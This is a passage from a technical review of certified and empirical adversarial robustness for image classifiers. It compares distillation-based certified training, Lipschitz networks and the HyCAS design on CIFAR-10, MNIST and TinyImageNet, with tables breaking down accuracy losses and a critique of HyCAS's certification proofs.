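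The first term trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. These target probabilities correspond to a finite margin, whereas ordinary adversarial training can always lower its loss by enlarging the margin. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, reducing α raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once the interval term became too weak.

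Melis and colleagues certified the trained network with a complete verifier, which splits each problem into cases until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 without extra data. All the networks except SortNet are ReLU networks.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss alone | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
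| MTL-IBP: interval and PGD losses | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST: teacher's internal features | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT: teacher's class probabilities | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At radius 2/255, combining the two losses adds about nine points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, the best ReLU network is only 0.56 points ahead of the interval loss alone. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network built for the ℓ∞ norm, beats all the ReLU networks at 8/255 but is far behind the combined methods at 2/255.

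### Where the accuracy goes

Melis and colleagues both attacked and certified their networks, so their results show where accuracy is lost between an adversarially trained teacher and its certified student. The loss has three parts:

- clean accuracy that the student gives up to become certifiable;
- images that the student classifies correctly but AutoAttack breaks;
- images that survive AutoAttack but have no certificate.

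The last group contains any images that are robust but not proved to be so, and any that a stronger attack would break. The table gives the parts in percentage points, and all radii are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher's clean accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Attacked | Unresolved | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 98.53 |
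| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 0.58 | 4.21 | 0.66 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 9.46 | 10.82 | 3.31 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 19.86 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 6.72 | 8.92 | 2.95 | 28.19 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to the student's certified accuracy. The student misclassifies most of the images that lower its certified accuracy, either unperturbed or under attack.

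The student's clean accuracy was almost 20 points below the teacher's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 5.30 points lower. Much of the teacher's extra clean accuracy is therefore not robust. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the student was slightly more accurate under attack than the teacher, at 94.64% against 93.83%.

For the teachers, almost all images that survive an attack have been neither proven robust nor shown to be vulnerable. The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images are too few to establish this, because the result is consistent with a certified share of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

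Even so, the teacher's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 exceeds the student's by at most 6.15 points, because the teacher's is at most 41.99% and the student's is at least 35.84%. The student could also be the more robust of the two.

A network with higher certified accuracy isn't always more robust. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with the same teacher and settings as AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with 68.38% and 65.20% for AD-CERT. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. AD-CERT's range is entirely inside CC-DIST's, so these tests show that AD-CERT is easier to certify but not which network is more robust.

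Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for LipNeXt, so we can't divide its accuracy loss in the same way. On CIFAR-10, their best network has 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 108/255. The 36.9-point gap could consist mostly of images that an attack can make the network misclassify, or mostly of robust images that the method fails to certify. Running AutoAttack on the same network would narrow this down.

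### Does HyCAS do well on both measures?

Dhar and colleagues claim that their design, HyCAS, improves both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. It replaces each convolution in a standard network with three parallel streams: one removes high frequencies, one limits the spectral norm of its filters and one uses random filters. Each stream then multiplies its features by random masks. On CIFAR-10, they report 44.3% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.75 and 70.1% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

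These two figures describe different networks and different threats. Dhar and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise for the certified results, which use the ℓ2 norm, and with adversarial examples for the attack results, which use ℓ∞. Covering every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the certified accuracy they report is already down to 23.4% at radius 1.5. Even if all the figures are correct, certified accuracy at 8/255 is at least 46 points below accuracy under attack.

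The certificates are also flawed because the paper concludes that a stack of blocks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, when its proof shows this only for each block. The bounds multiply across blocks, so ten blocks give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The training algorithm rescales the last layer to bring the constant back to 2, but rescaling doesn't change the certified radius. The CIFAR-10 network has about 100 convolutions to replace, for which the bound would be around 10³⁰. Dividing any plausible margin by that number would give a radius too small to be useful.

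Two other problems weaken the proof. It assumes that the random masks do not depend on the features they multiply, but the appendix computes them partly from those features. The certification algorithm also calculates one radius for a smoothed classifier and another for a classifier without input noise, then returns the prediction with the larger radius. Each radius guarantees only its own classifier's prediction. If one classifier predicts "cat" with radius 0.50 and the other predicts "dog" with radius 0.45, a small perturbation could make the second radius larger and change the answer to "dog".

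HyCAS still needs to be tested against stronger attacks. Dhar and colleagues kept the internal noise fixed while building each adversarial example, although they note that attacks which average over such noise have broken earlier randomised defences. On four medical datasets, HyCAS has identical scores and standard deviations under PGD and the stronger adaptive version of PGD, while most other methods' scores differ. This suggests a copying error. HyCAS therefore doesn't yet show that one network can lead on both measures.

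### How much of the gap comes from scale?

Brau and colleagues report 74% robust accuracy for the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. They do not state the radius, but this benchmark usually uses ℓ∞ 8/255. Assuming their figure is for that radius, the results at 8/255 compare as follows.

| Network | Extra data | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model | 300M generated images | 74 | not reported |
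| AD-CERT's teacher | none | 41.99 | about 0, from ten images |
| AD-CERT's student | none | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | none | not reported | 40.39 |

The best model's accuracy under attack is 38 points higher than the student's certified accuracy. About 32 of those points separate the best model from the small teacher, and both of those networks were trained adversarially. Another 5.3 points separate the teacher from the student under attack. The remaining 0.85 points, between the student's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, are unresolved. Most of the gap therefore reflects differences in data, computation and architecture rather than accuracy lost to certification.

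It is uncertain whether certified networks could make up those 32 points with the same resources. In the ℓ2 norm, generated images added more than 11 points to LipNeXt's certified accuracy at the largest radius, and a larger network raised it slightly further. Interval methods may benefit less from larger networks, because their bounds loosen with depth.

Adversarial training also requires more and more computation. The 74% model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. According to the scaling law that Brau and colleagues cite, accuracy would level off at about 90%, and closing the remaining gap would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.
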